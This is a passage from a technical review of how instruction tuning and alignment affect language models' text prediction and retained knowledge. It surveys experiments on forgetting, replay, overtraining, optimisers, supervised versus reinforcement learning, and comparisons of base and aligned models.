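One popular explanation of the rise in loss is that a tuned model starts by assigning too much probability to the wrong kind of document. It builds on *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which describes a language model as inferring from the text so far what kind of source produced it. In this account, instruction tuning shifts the model's starting probabilities from web pages toward conversations without changing what it has learned about either. Prompting experiments test this explanation directly, but arithmetic already limits how much of the rise it can account for.

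Let w be the probability that an ideal predictor gives at the outset to "this is web text". Its probability for a whole document x is

Q(x) = w·Q_web(x) + (1 − w)·Q_chat(x)

Q(x) is at least w·Q_web(x), so the predictor's total loss on the document exceeds that of a pure web-text predictor by at most −log w, however long the document is. If tuning lowers w from 0.99 to 0.01, the total loss rises by at most log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 nats, which is 0.0046 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

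The added loss is so small because the model soon corrects its guess as it reads the text. If w is 0.01 and each token favours the web-text explanation by half a nat on average, the odds are even again after about nine tokens. A rise of 0.20 nats per token over 1,024 tokens totals 205 nats, and a changed guess could produce that only if w fell to about 10⁻⁸⁹. The bound is looser for very short documents. With w at 0.01, a changed guess could add 0.20 nats per token to a 23-token document, but not to an article.

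Experiments with small transformers agree with this calculation. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained models on artificial sequences from three families of sources without telling them which family each sequence came from. Not knowing the family adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to an ideal predictor's total loss, however long the sequence. Over the first four predictions, it added 0.18 bits for the ideal predictor and 0.21 for two trained transformers.

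In another test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbol labels to give a trained transformer sequences from outside the family it was trained on. After 1,024 tokens, its loss was still 2.31 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, close to the permanent gap of 2.24 bits they had calculated in advance. Their sequences used at most 64 symbols and their largest model had 26 million parameters, so the measured and calculated gaps may agree less closely in large language models.

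Rises of 0.2 to 0.4 nats per token on long web text therefore require a change that lasts through the document. The model's predictions within web text may have changed, or it may have become worse at using the text to correct its initial guess about the source. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) gives some evidence that predictions within a source can change. In models fine-tuned on one of several artificial sources, the estimated predictions within sources changed as well as the initial guess, and in larger models the guess changed much more slowly. Plotting the loss at each position in real text would help separate these two effects, because a changed guess adds loss mainly at the start of a document.

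A persistent change is not necessarily erasure. Sharpening affects every token of a document, and one temperature setting reverses it.

### Curvature: why the same learning can cost more or less

How much the pretraining loss rises also depends on which weights tuning changes. Near a minimum of that loss, moving the weights by a vector δ raises it by about

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Imagine two directions in which a step of length 0.1 improves the instruction loss by the same amount. If the curvature is 100 in one direction, the step adds 0.5 nats to the pretraining loss. If it is 0.01 in the other, the step adds 0.00005. A model can therefore learn new behaviour at almost no cost to text prediction if its weights move in flat directions. Ordinary instruction tuning takes no account of H,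 so nothing in the objective steers it towards them. (The formula holds only for small steps, and since pretraining usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, some steps may even lower the loss.)

Measurements during pretraining suggest that many changes to a model's weights barely affect its predictions. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, followed models of five sizes late in their training. The squared distance the weights moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The corresponding distance between the models' log-likelihoods on 10,000 texts grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps. At those rates, taking ten times as many steps multiplies the first distance by ten but the second by only about 1.6. The team attributes this to many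 different settings of the weights computing nearly the same function. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that the size of the weight change did not consistently predict forgetting after fine-tuning.

A rise in loss also doesn't show that a model has learned anything. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of small models, which teaches them nothing. Perplexity on web text still rose, and it rose more with stronger noise and after longer pretraining. The larger rise in Tibrewal and colleagues' memory model could likewise come from its weights moving in directions where loss rises faster.

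A step along a flat direction can still damage facts. H, like the loss, is an average over tokens. If a direction affects only a fact that matters for one token in 1,000, its curvature in H is a thousandth of its curvature on that token, so it looks flat even when a step along it destroys the fact.

### Which inferences from loss to knowledge hold

During pretraining, loss is a reasonable guide to capability. Arora and Goyal cite evidence that perplexity tracks performance on tests with worked examples as training proceeds, and their theory assumes that errors on suitable questions closely follow excess loss. Instruction tuning optimises a different loss, so there is no reason to expect that relation to hold.

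Valid inferences from loss to accuracy are mostly about individual tokens. Arora and Goyal prove that if the excess loss (the loss above the text's entropy) at some position is ε nats, there is a two-way question about the next word that the model gets wrong with a probability of at most √(2ε). An excess of 0.005 nats limits the error to 10%, but an excess of 0.41 nats limits it only to 91%, which is uninformative because random guessing is wrong half the time. When the text allows only one continuation, such as a date that the context fully determines, the entropy is close to zero, so nearly all the measured loss is excess. A low loss on such a token shows that the model can supply the fact in that context, provided the answer doesn't appear earlier in the text.

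The average excess loss only limits the share of positions where the excess is large. Because excess loss is never negative, an average of E nats means that at most a share E/k of positions can have an excess of k nats or more. With an average of 0.0045 nats, at most one position in 1,000 can have an excess of 4.5 nats or more. With an average of 1.3 nats, roughly the dense baseline's excess by the Chinchilla formula, the limit for the same excess is 29% of positions, which rules out very little. A constant loss during tuning doesn't tighten this limit, because better predictions of common words can offset worse predictions of rare facts.

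A higher average loss shows that the model predicts the measured text less well, but it doesn't show which facts the model still stores. Even a high loss on the token that states a fact shows only that the model is unlikely to produce the fact in that context, and another prompt may still elicit it. Correct answers are stronger evidence of what a model knows than failures are. If a model reliably beats guessing on questions that don't contain their own answers, tuning cannot have erased all the knowledge those questions require, even if its loss rose.

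Roitman's perplexity test takes a jump in perplexity as a sign of erasure and stable perplexity as a sign of suppression. Neither inference is reliable, because sharpening makes perplexity jump without erasing anything, and training can erase a rare fact while perplexity hardly moves.

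## Controlled experiments on how far forgetting goes

Tibrewal and colleagues' two models differed in design, depth and parameter count, so it is hard to say why one model's loss rose more. Other researchers have changed one factor at a time, such as the amount of tuning data, the length of pretraining or the training method. In several of these experiments, models that learned a new task equally well forgot very different amounts.

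### Model size, tuning data and replay

Bethune and colleagues pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on twelve kinds of text, including arXiv papers, computer code, emails and Wikipedia. The new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and replayed pretraining text made up 0 to 5% of the training mix. Trying every combination took 1,500 runs. In each run, the team measured pretraining loss when the model best predicted held-out text from the new domain, before it began to memorise its training examples.

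For each domain, they fitted the formula

L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)·N)^α + E

L₀ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants that differ between domains. α sets how fast forgetting shrinks as models grow, β sets how fast it grows with D, and B sets how much the pretraining text reduces it. Forgetting grows with D because the model takes more steps to reach its best point, so its weights drift further.

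E is a small rise in pretraining loss that appears whatever the new text is. The team attributes it to the learning rate, which is very low at the end of pretraining. Under this explanation, fine-tuning raises the learning rate again and undoes some of the late improvement, as would continued training on pretraining text at the higher rate.

For arXiv papers, the constants are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. N and D have to be raw counts, since entering them in millions would give the smallest model a rise of about 270 nats. With 30 million tokens and no replay, the predicted rise for the 41-million-parameter model is

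1523 × (3 × 10⁷)^0.30 / (4.1 × 10⁷)^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 nats

For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, the first term shrinks to 0.05 and the total to 0.11. The constant E, which is unrelated to arXiv papers, therefore accounts for more than half of this model's rise.

The next table gives the rises that the formula predicts for three domains, in nats per token, after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

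| New text | 41M model, no replay | 41M model, 1% replay | 1.27B model, no replay | 1.27B model, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, or about 0.015 nats when the loss is 3. That makes it accurate enough for the small model's large rises, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 nats are too close to the average error to mean much.

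Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. This is nearly true of the large model, but by their formula the small one still loses 0.22 nats on arXiv papers, a third of what it would lose without replay. In one run, the model reached its best point after replaying only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text. Replay hardly changed how well the models learned the new text, and some replay even helped when new text was scarce. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx used the same idea with much more replay.

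The team suggests that size matters because small models have to divide a limited capacity between old and new text, whereas large models have room for both. The formula also treats replay as added capacity, since the factor (1 + Bp) multiplies N, but replay adds no parameters. If replay lets a small model keep most of its old predictions and learn the new text just as well, the model already had room for both. Without replay, it may forget simply because nothing in the training objective stops its weights from drifting.

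The 600,000 replayed tokens are about 0.01% of the smallest model's pretraining text, far too few to reteach individual facts, so replay must be protecting something more general about how the model predicts web text. This fits the earlier estimate that rises in loss of several tenths of a nat reflect a broad change in prediction.

The formula is also limited because the experiment does not separate the effect of model size from that of pretraining length. Each model received very roughly 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the larger models were also pretrained for longer.

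With that caution, the formula can be used to test one explanation for why the loss of Tibrewal and colleagues' memory model rose about twice as much as the baseline's. The memory model's backbone has 148 million parameters, compared with 203 million in the baseline, and a smaller network should forget more. Across the twelve domains, α lies between 0.32 and 0.81. Even at 0.81, the smaller backbone would increase the forgetting term by only 29%. Backbone size alone therefore looks like too weak an explanation, although the dialogues used for tuning lie outside the range of the fitted data.

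### Longer pretraining makes a model easier to disturb

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, varying the length of pretraining from 4 to 128 billion tokens at each model size. They then disturbed the weights in two ways.

The first was the random noise described earlier, which raised C4 perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. Without noise, models kept improving with longer pretraining. Perplexity after adding noise therefore follows a U-shaped curve, first falling as pretraining gets longer and then rising. With stronger noise, the rise starts earlier in pretraining.

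The team derived this behaviour for a simple network of two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to damage. If the weight matrices have d rows and columns and the noise has standard deviation γ, extending pretraining by one feature changes the expected loss after noise by at least

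(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Pretraining learns the weakest features last, so if it runs long enough, it can learn features that raise the loss once noise is added.

As a second disturbance, the team fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. At a fixed learning rate, C4 perplexity again rose more in models that had been pretrained longer. At high learning rates, perplexity after tuning also fell and then rose as pretraining lengthened. The team calls this catastrophic overtraining. A lower learning rate can postpone it, but the model often learns the new task less well. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened C4 perplexity for four of the six fine-tuning datasets.

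The effect appeared in the benchmark scores of OLMo-1B, a larger, open model whose developers published versions saved during pretraining. Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned several of these versions on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was about 2% worse on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. It also scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with a reference model's. Overall, it dropped to the level of a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

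The saved versions all come from one pretraining run with a changing learning rate, so they differ in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. The small-model experiments avoid this problem because each model completed its own learning-rate schedule.

A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. It may not have trained for long enough, since 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2,500 per parameter. Larger models might also be less susceptible, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Overtraining is unlikely to explain the gap between Tibrewal and colleagues' models, which were both trained on the same 9.6 billion tokens, fewer than 50 per parameter.

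### Showing the model its tuning data early

Tuning data can also be included in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. They pretrained each model on C4, then trained it on either music data or FLAN, a collection of instruction-tuning data. Finally, they fine-tuned it on different data and measured what it had retained from the second stage. For some models, they had also mixed part or all of the second-stage data into the pretraining text, with each example appearing once.

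In one set of runs, the 135-million-parameter models trained on music until their held-out loss stopped improving. By then, early exposure made almost no difference to the loss. After training on chemistry text, however, the models with more early exposure predicted music better. Two models can therefore have nearly the same loss after tuning but differ in how much they forget later.

The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, which might have explained the result, so the team ran a second comparison in which every model saw the music data once. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the lowest loss right after that stage. Moving some of it into pretraining gave a higher loss then but a lower one after the chemistry stage, so the timing of the data mattered as well as the amount. Early exposure also improved the trade-off between loss on C4 and loss on the second-stage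 data across all four combinations of second and third stage.

Feng and colleagues judge all of this by loss, because accuracy is noisy and close to chance at these sizes. They cite earlier findings that models with equal pretraining loss perform equally well on tasks, but that relation need not hold after tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how well the models still predict text, but it doesn't establish how much knowledge they retain.

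### Optimisers compared at equal learning

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of examples into changes to its weights. AdamW, a standard optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally large in every direction it changes.

Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, compared how much worse a model gets at predicting web text when fine-tuned with each optimiser. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Pythia-70M (70 million) for 64 steps on four kinds of data. For each optimiser, they tried eleven learning rates, kept the runs that reached a common loss on the new data, and reported the one with the lowest web-text loss. This compares the optimisers at equal loss on the new data, each at its best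 learning rate among those tried.

The table shows how much the loss on held-out web text rose, in nats per token.

| New data | GPT-2 small, AdamW | GPT-2 small, Muon | Pythia-70M, AdamW | Pythia-70M, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Music | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Instruction-following chat | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

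Averaged over the four datasets, Muon caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in GPT-2 small and 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M. Plain gradient descent caused the least, but its runs started from models that were clearly worse at web text, so Geetika and colleagues do not treat its results as comparable.

In the instruction-following runs, Pythia-70M's web-text loss rose by 0.21 nats with one optimiser and 0.37 with the other, close to the 0.20 and 0.41 that Tibrewal and colleagues found for their two models in the memory experiment. Yet both Pythia runs reached the same loss on the new chat data. Web-text loss can therefore rise much more without any better fit to dialogue, which weakens the inference that the memory model's backbone must have adapted more.

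The reason for Muon's larger effect is less clear. The team suspects that part of it comes from switching optimisers, because the starting model had been pretrained with AdamW. They describe one shared starting model, but their results list a different starting loss for each optimiser. For Pythia-70M, each of these losses is within about 0.001 nats of the loss the model reached after a further round of pretraining with the same optimiser. If the Muon runs started from models already trained with Muon, the switch explains less of the effect, and the difference between optimisers may reflect both stages of training.

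### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. They trained it on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting.

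They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods and settled on

KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from the new task

where π₀ is the model before this training and π the model after it. The measure is convenient because it requires no data from the old tasks. They tested it most thoroughly on their digit-labelling network, which had also learned to recognise items of clothing. Further training used only the digits, and the team measured how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The summed size of the weight changes explained 34%, and changes in the network's internal activations explained at most 55%. For the language models, the figure for KL divergence was 71%.

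An intervention supports the idea that the divergence itself matters. Since each digit has several correct labels, the team could calculate which were closest to the network's existing predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. The model's final predictions seem to matter more than the training method.

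The team also proved, for a simplified setting, why reinforcement learning stays close to the old model. Suppose the old model gives a total probability s to correct answers. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution q(y) = π₀(y)/s, and

KL(q‖π₀) = −log s

No other distribution that is always correct lies closer to π₀ by this measure. If s is 0.25, the distance is 1.39 nats. A supervised dataset might instead insist on one particular correct answer to which the old model gave a probability of 0.001. Always giving that answer would put the model 6.9 nats away. (The proof concerns KL(π‖π₀), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). In the digit experiment the two did almost equally well, at 93% and 96%.)

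Shenfeld and colleagues found that Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost a similar amount of older ability when supervised training brought them to high accuracy on the science questions. Bethune and colleagues found much less forgetting in larger models, but they compared models at their lowest loss on the same text and measured text prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models at equal skill and measured benchmark scores, so both results can be right.

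### Why a second team found a weaker link

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Retaining by Doing* that models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, MMLU, or arithmetic puzzles called Countdown. They then tested the models on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU questions with answers from a larger model, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tests.

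The team then tested which parts of the reinforcement-learning method limit forgetting. Removing its penalty for drifting from the old model made little difference in most settings. A simpler algorithm also caused little forgetting, though the model learned less. Supervised training improved greatly when the team replaced the training answers at the start of each pass with fresh ones from the current model. They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes mainly from training on the model's own recent answers.

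But across their results, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. A straight line fitted to those results would explain 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language-model results.

Much of the difference probably comes from pooling, since the 0.52 figure combines eighteen results from two models, three training methods and three tasks. Divergence reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 61 on the other two tasks, yet scores fell by similar amounts. Values that high suggest that the estimate sums divergence over all the tokens of an answer, which would produce larger values for tasks with long answers. Within each task, the published values give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These correlations are rough, with six results per task, but they are much closer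 to the original finding.

Pooling does not explain all of the correlation. Within a task, most of the correlation comes from the wide gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training. Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of supervised data, one written by a larger model and one made up of correct answers the model itself wrote before training. In four of the six comparisons, the run with the larger KL divergence forgot less. KL divergence separated reinforcement learning from supervised training in these experiments, but it did not reliably rank the supervised runs by how much they forgot.

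The runs on self-written answers fit poorly with the simple version of the theory. In the proof, keeping only a model's own correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to its original distribution. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own correct MMLU answers, and its divergence was 39, compared with 4 after reinforcement learning. Training on data close to a model's predictions can still move the model far from them, for example through repeated large updates on a small sample. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting in such runs, but the model learned less of the target task.

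Some of the drops are hard to explain as lost knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Two passes through 10,000 arithmetic puzzles are unlikely to erase everything a model needs for conversation. The model may have begun to treat every request as a puzzle, which would mean its conversational ability was suppressed, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would restore its answers.

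### How closely these experiments resemble instruction tuning

Few of these experiments studied the step from a base model to one that follows instructions. Bethune and colleagues trained on documents from particular domains, without requests and answers. Shenfeld and colleagues started with language models that already followed instructions, as did Chen and colleagues, so both measured the effect of later specialisation. The closest matches to instruction tuning of a base model are the tuning of OLMo-1B, the FLAN runs and the training on chat data in the optimiser comparison.

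The studies also measure forgetting differently. Bethune and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Geetika and colleagues use loss, so they would count a model as having forgotten even if it had only become overconfident about web text. The two studies of reinforcement learning use benchmark scores and do not track pretraining loss. Springer and colleagues use benchmark scores for OLMo and C4 perplexity for the small models. Tibrewal and colleagues tracked both pretraining loss and benchmark scores in the same instruction-tuned model, but none of these studies does so in its main results.

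## Text prediction in released models before and after alignment

Developers often release the weights of both a base model and its post-trained version, so outside researchers can test how well the two predict the same text. Most of these models are larger than the ones in the controlled experiments, and the post-trained versions have usually gone through instruction tuning followed by preference training or reinforcement learning. Comparing a released pair therefore measures the combined effect of these stages and cannot show which one caused a change.

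### Nine kinds of text

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They tested Meta's Llama 2 against two aligned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the open model OLMo against its own aligned version. They used nine text collections: Wikipedia, the web collection C4, arXiv papers, two collections written after the models were developed (BBC news and newer arXiv papers), a set of instructions with answers, and three sets of conversations with assistants.

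The aligned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. Li and colleagues show the increases only in a chart, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives figures for two similar pairs of base and aligned models on its own test text. Perplexity rose by more than 4 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and by nearly 3 for an aligned OLMo of the same size. If the base model's perplexity were 8, a rise of 4 would increase the loss by about 0.41 nats per token.

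The rise was uneven across the text. *BehaviorBox* searches for kinds of phrase that one model predicts clearly better than another. It found 26 for the Llama pair, and the chat model was better on 17 of them, including narrative style, web markup and some grammatical constructions. The base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting.

Training on conversations can be expected to make a model worse at predicting web pages. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a Polish model, attributes a slight rise in perplexity to instruction tuning, which it says leaves the model less attuned to text without chat formatting. But Li and colleagues also found higher perplexity on instructions and conversations. One reason may be that reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not train the model to match the full range of answers that other writers would give. Another may be that the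 scores include users' messages, which instruction tuning usually leaves out of the loss.

### The order of candidate words also changed

Overconfidence alone can raise the loss without changing the order in which the model ranks candidate words, as in the earlier example of sharpening. Li and colleagues tested for this with Lambada, in which a model predicts the last word of a story passage. They ignored the probabilities and counted how many wrong words the model ranked above the right one.

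| Llama 2 model | Exact matches (%) | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.41 | 7.62 |
| 7B aligned | 56.70 | 9.99 |
| 70B base | 67.60 | 6.18 |
| 70B aligned | 66.47 | 8.64 |

Uniform sharpening would have left these numbers unchanged. The smaller model's exact-match score fell by almost 12 points. The larger model's fell by about one point, which is too small to mean much, but its average number of wrong guesses rose by 40%. A few passages with the right word very far down the list could account for much of that rise, since the number of wrong guesses per passage is limited only by the vocabulary size.

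On human-written text, the aligned models gave slightly more words a probability above 10⁻⁸ than the base models did. This is also evidence against uniform sharpening, which lowers every already tiny probability and so could only have reduced that count.

### Further training on the target text

Li and colleagues then tested whether the aligned models retained the base models' predictive ability in their weights but didn't use it. They trained the base and aligned models further on text from each collection and measured perplexity again. The aligned models still predicted worse than the base models, even on conversations and instructions. This is evidence against a purely superficial change, because further training should easily undo a simple shift in confidence or style.

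Harder relearning does not prove erasure, though. The aligned model starts with a higher loss, so it may still be behind after limited training even if its knowledge is intact. Its weights may also have moved to a point where training on ordinary text is slower. Stronger tests would be to train both models until their losses stop falling, or to check whether the aligned model relearns that kind of text faster than a model that has never seen it learns it. The team claims only that recovery is not trivial, and names the lack of repeated runs as a limitation.

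*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes Llama 3 models trained to write the user's side of a conversation, starting from either a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Starting from the base model gave better results on five of six measures at 1 billion parameters and on four of six at 8 billion. These measures assess the conversations the models write, so they are only indirect evidence about text prediction.

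### Eleven newer pairs

More recent models show the same rise in loss, but its size varies greatly. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) compared eleven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on professionally written short stories. Each model received a story up to some point and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. Sui measured the model's loss on its own continuation and on the author's.

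The paper reports the model's loss on its own text and the gap between that loss and its loss on human text. Adding the two gives an estimate of the loss on human text. The table shows the results for stories from *The New Yorker*, in nats per token.

| Model | Own text, base | Own text, tuned | Human text, base | Human text, tuned | Rise on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.11 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
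| OLMo 2 13B | 1.07 | 0.98 | 2.32 | 2.40 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 2.20 | 2.23 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.16 | 0.91 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1.09 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 2.60 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 2.37 | 2.54 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.19 | 0.89 | 2.59 | 2.89 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.06 | 1.10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.14 | 0.76 | 2.50 | 2.94 | 0.44 |
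| Gemma 3 12B | 1.11 | 0.81 | 2.34 | 2.63 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2.26 | 2.61 | 0.35 |

The estimated loss on human text rises in every pair, though barely for Mistral Small and the largest OLMo 2. The rises of 0.20 and 0.41 nats in Tibrewal and colleagues' experiment would fall within this range. The rise is smaller for larger OLMo 2 models, but the three Gemma models show no such pattern. A second set of stories, from writing workshops, gives similar rises, from 0.02 nats for Mistral Small to 0.50 nats for OLMo 3 7B.

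The figures are approximate, because the sum of two medians may not equal the median of the sums. Multiplying the loss on a model's own text by the published ratio of the two losses gives increases within 0.04 nats of those in the table. The absolute levels are less certain, because Sui had exact probabilities only for each model's 20 most likely tokens and estimated the rest in a way that probably makes the loss on human text too low. In a separate check, the tuned Llama model has a loss of 3.11 on the *New Yorker* stories, well above the 2.54 in the table. The change within a pair should be more reliable than either level.

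These results also suggest that a wrong initial guess about the kind of document doesn't fully explain why tuned models predict text worse. In Sui's test, the model was given the whole story up to the sentence it was predicting, which for most sentences meant hundreds of tokens. A wrong initial guess should have had little effect by then, yet most tuned models still predicted the next sentence noticeably worse.

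### Aligned models favour their own phrasing

In nine of the eleven pairs, the tuned model predicted its own text better than the base model predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern in Llama 2. Aligned models gave their most likely next token an average probability of almost 0.9 when continuing text they had generated, while base models averaged well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text.

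Some of this certainty comes from stock passages that recur across answers to the same prompt. The team collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the aligned model's answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a 25-token sequence. The base models reused long sequences much less, even when the team restricted them to likelier words so that their phrases were about as varied overall as the aligned model's.

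Li and colleagues suggest that these passages work as an outline. A model can write a long, coherent answer more easily if it can predict what it will write later, so training favours text that the model can predict. Predicting other people's documents instead requires spreading probability over everything a writer might plausibly do next. They argue that a model of fixed capacity must therefore trade one ability against the other.

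The two demands arise in different contexts, however. A model could be narrow when it answers a request and broad when it reads a news story, and the argument doesn't show that current models lack the capacity for both. In the replay experiments, a little pretraining text prevented much of the rise in loss while barely reducing performance on the new task. Mistral Small's nearly unchanged loss on human stories also suggests that the trade-off is at least partly avoidable.

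### Where base and aligned models agree

A different kind of comparison makes alignment look like a minor change. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The hypothesis came from LIMA, an earlier study in which supervised training on only 1,000 examples produced a good assistant.

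Lin and colleagues gave an aligned model a question and recorded its answer, always taking the most likely next token. For each position in the answer, they then gave the base model the question and the preceding tokens, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's next token. A token is unshifted if the base model also ranks it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama 2 Chat's answers were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. In each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of which had only supervised tuning, about 5 to 7% of tokens were shifted. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went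 on.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied whole answers and confirmed that alignment makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. On a set of disputed yes-or-no questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for base Llama 2 to 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. But the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and one answer often covered points that the base model spread over several. When a base answer contained something the chat model had left out, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer unhelpful.

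Lake and colleagues also got a base model to imitate the aligned one without any training, by putting example answers and hints about content in the prompt. Its answers resembled the aligned model's about as closely as the aligned model's answers resembled one another. The hints make this weaker evidence about what the base model knows, because they supply part of what the answer should contain.

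Reinforcement learning seems to shift fewer tokens than supervised tuning. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the token-shift test after training models on reasoning problems.

| Further training | Unshifted (%) | Marginal (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the table describes later specialisation. Zhang and colleagues also used different data and a learning rate five times higher for supervised training, which may explain part of the difference. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the same contrast on competition mathematics, using a measure that compares the two models' whole distributions at each position. Reinforcement learning changed far fewer positions than supervised training, and at those positions it was more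 likely to reorder the base model's leading candidates than to promote unlikely ones. Both results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Token-shift studies examine the aligned model's own answers, while perplexity studies use human writing. The aligned model is most confident on its own answers, and the base model can already infer from the preceding words what kind of answer to continue. Human writing often continues in ways that an aligned model would rarely choose.

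They also measure different things. A token-shift study measures only how the base model ranks the token the aligned model chose, whereas perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the words a human wrote. The two models can therefore agree on most tokens even when the aligned model's loss is much higher.

Even with 77.7% of tokens unshifted, the base model would choose a different token about once in every four or five. It keeps following the aligned model's text in the test only because the procedure replaces each differing choice with the aligned model's token.

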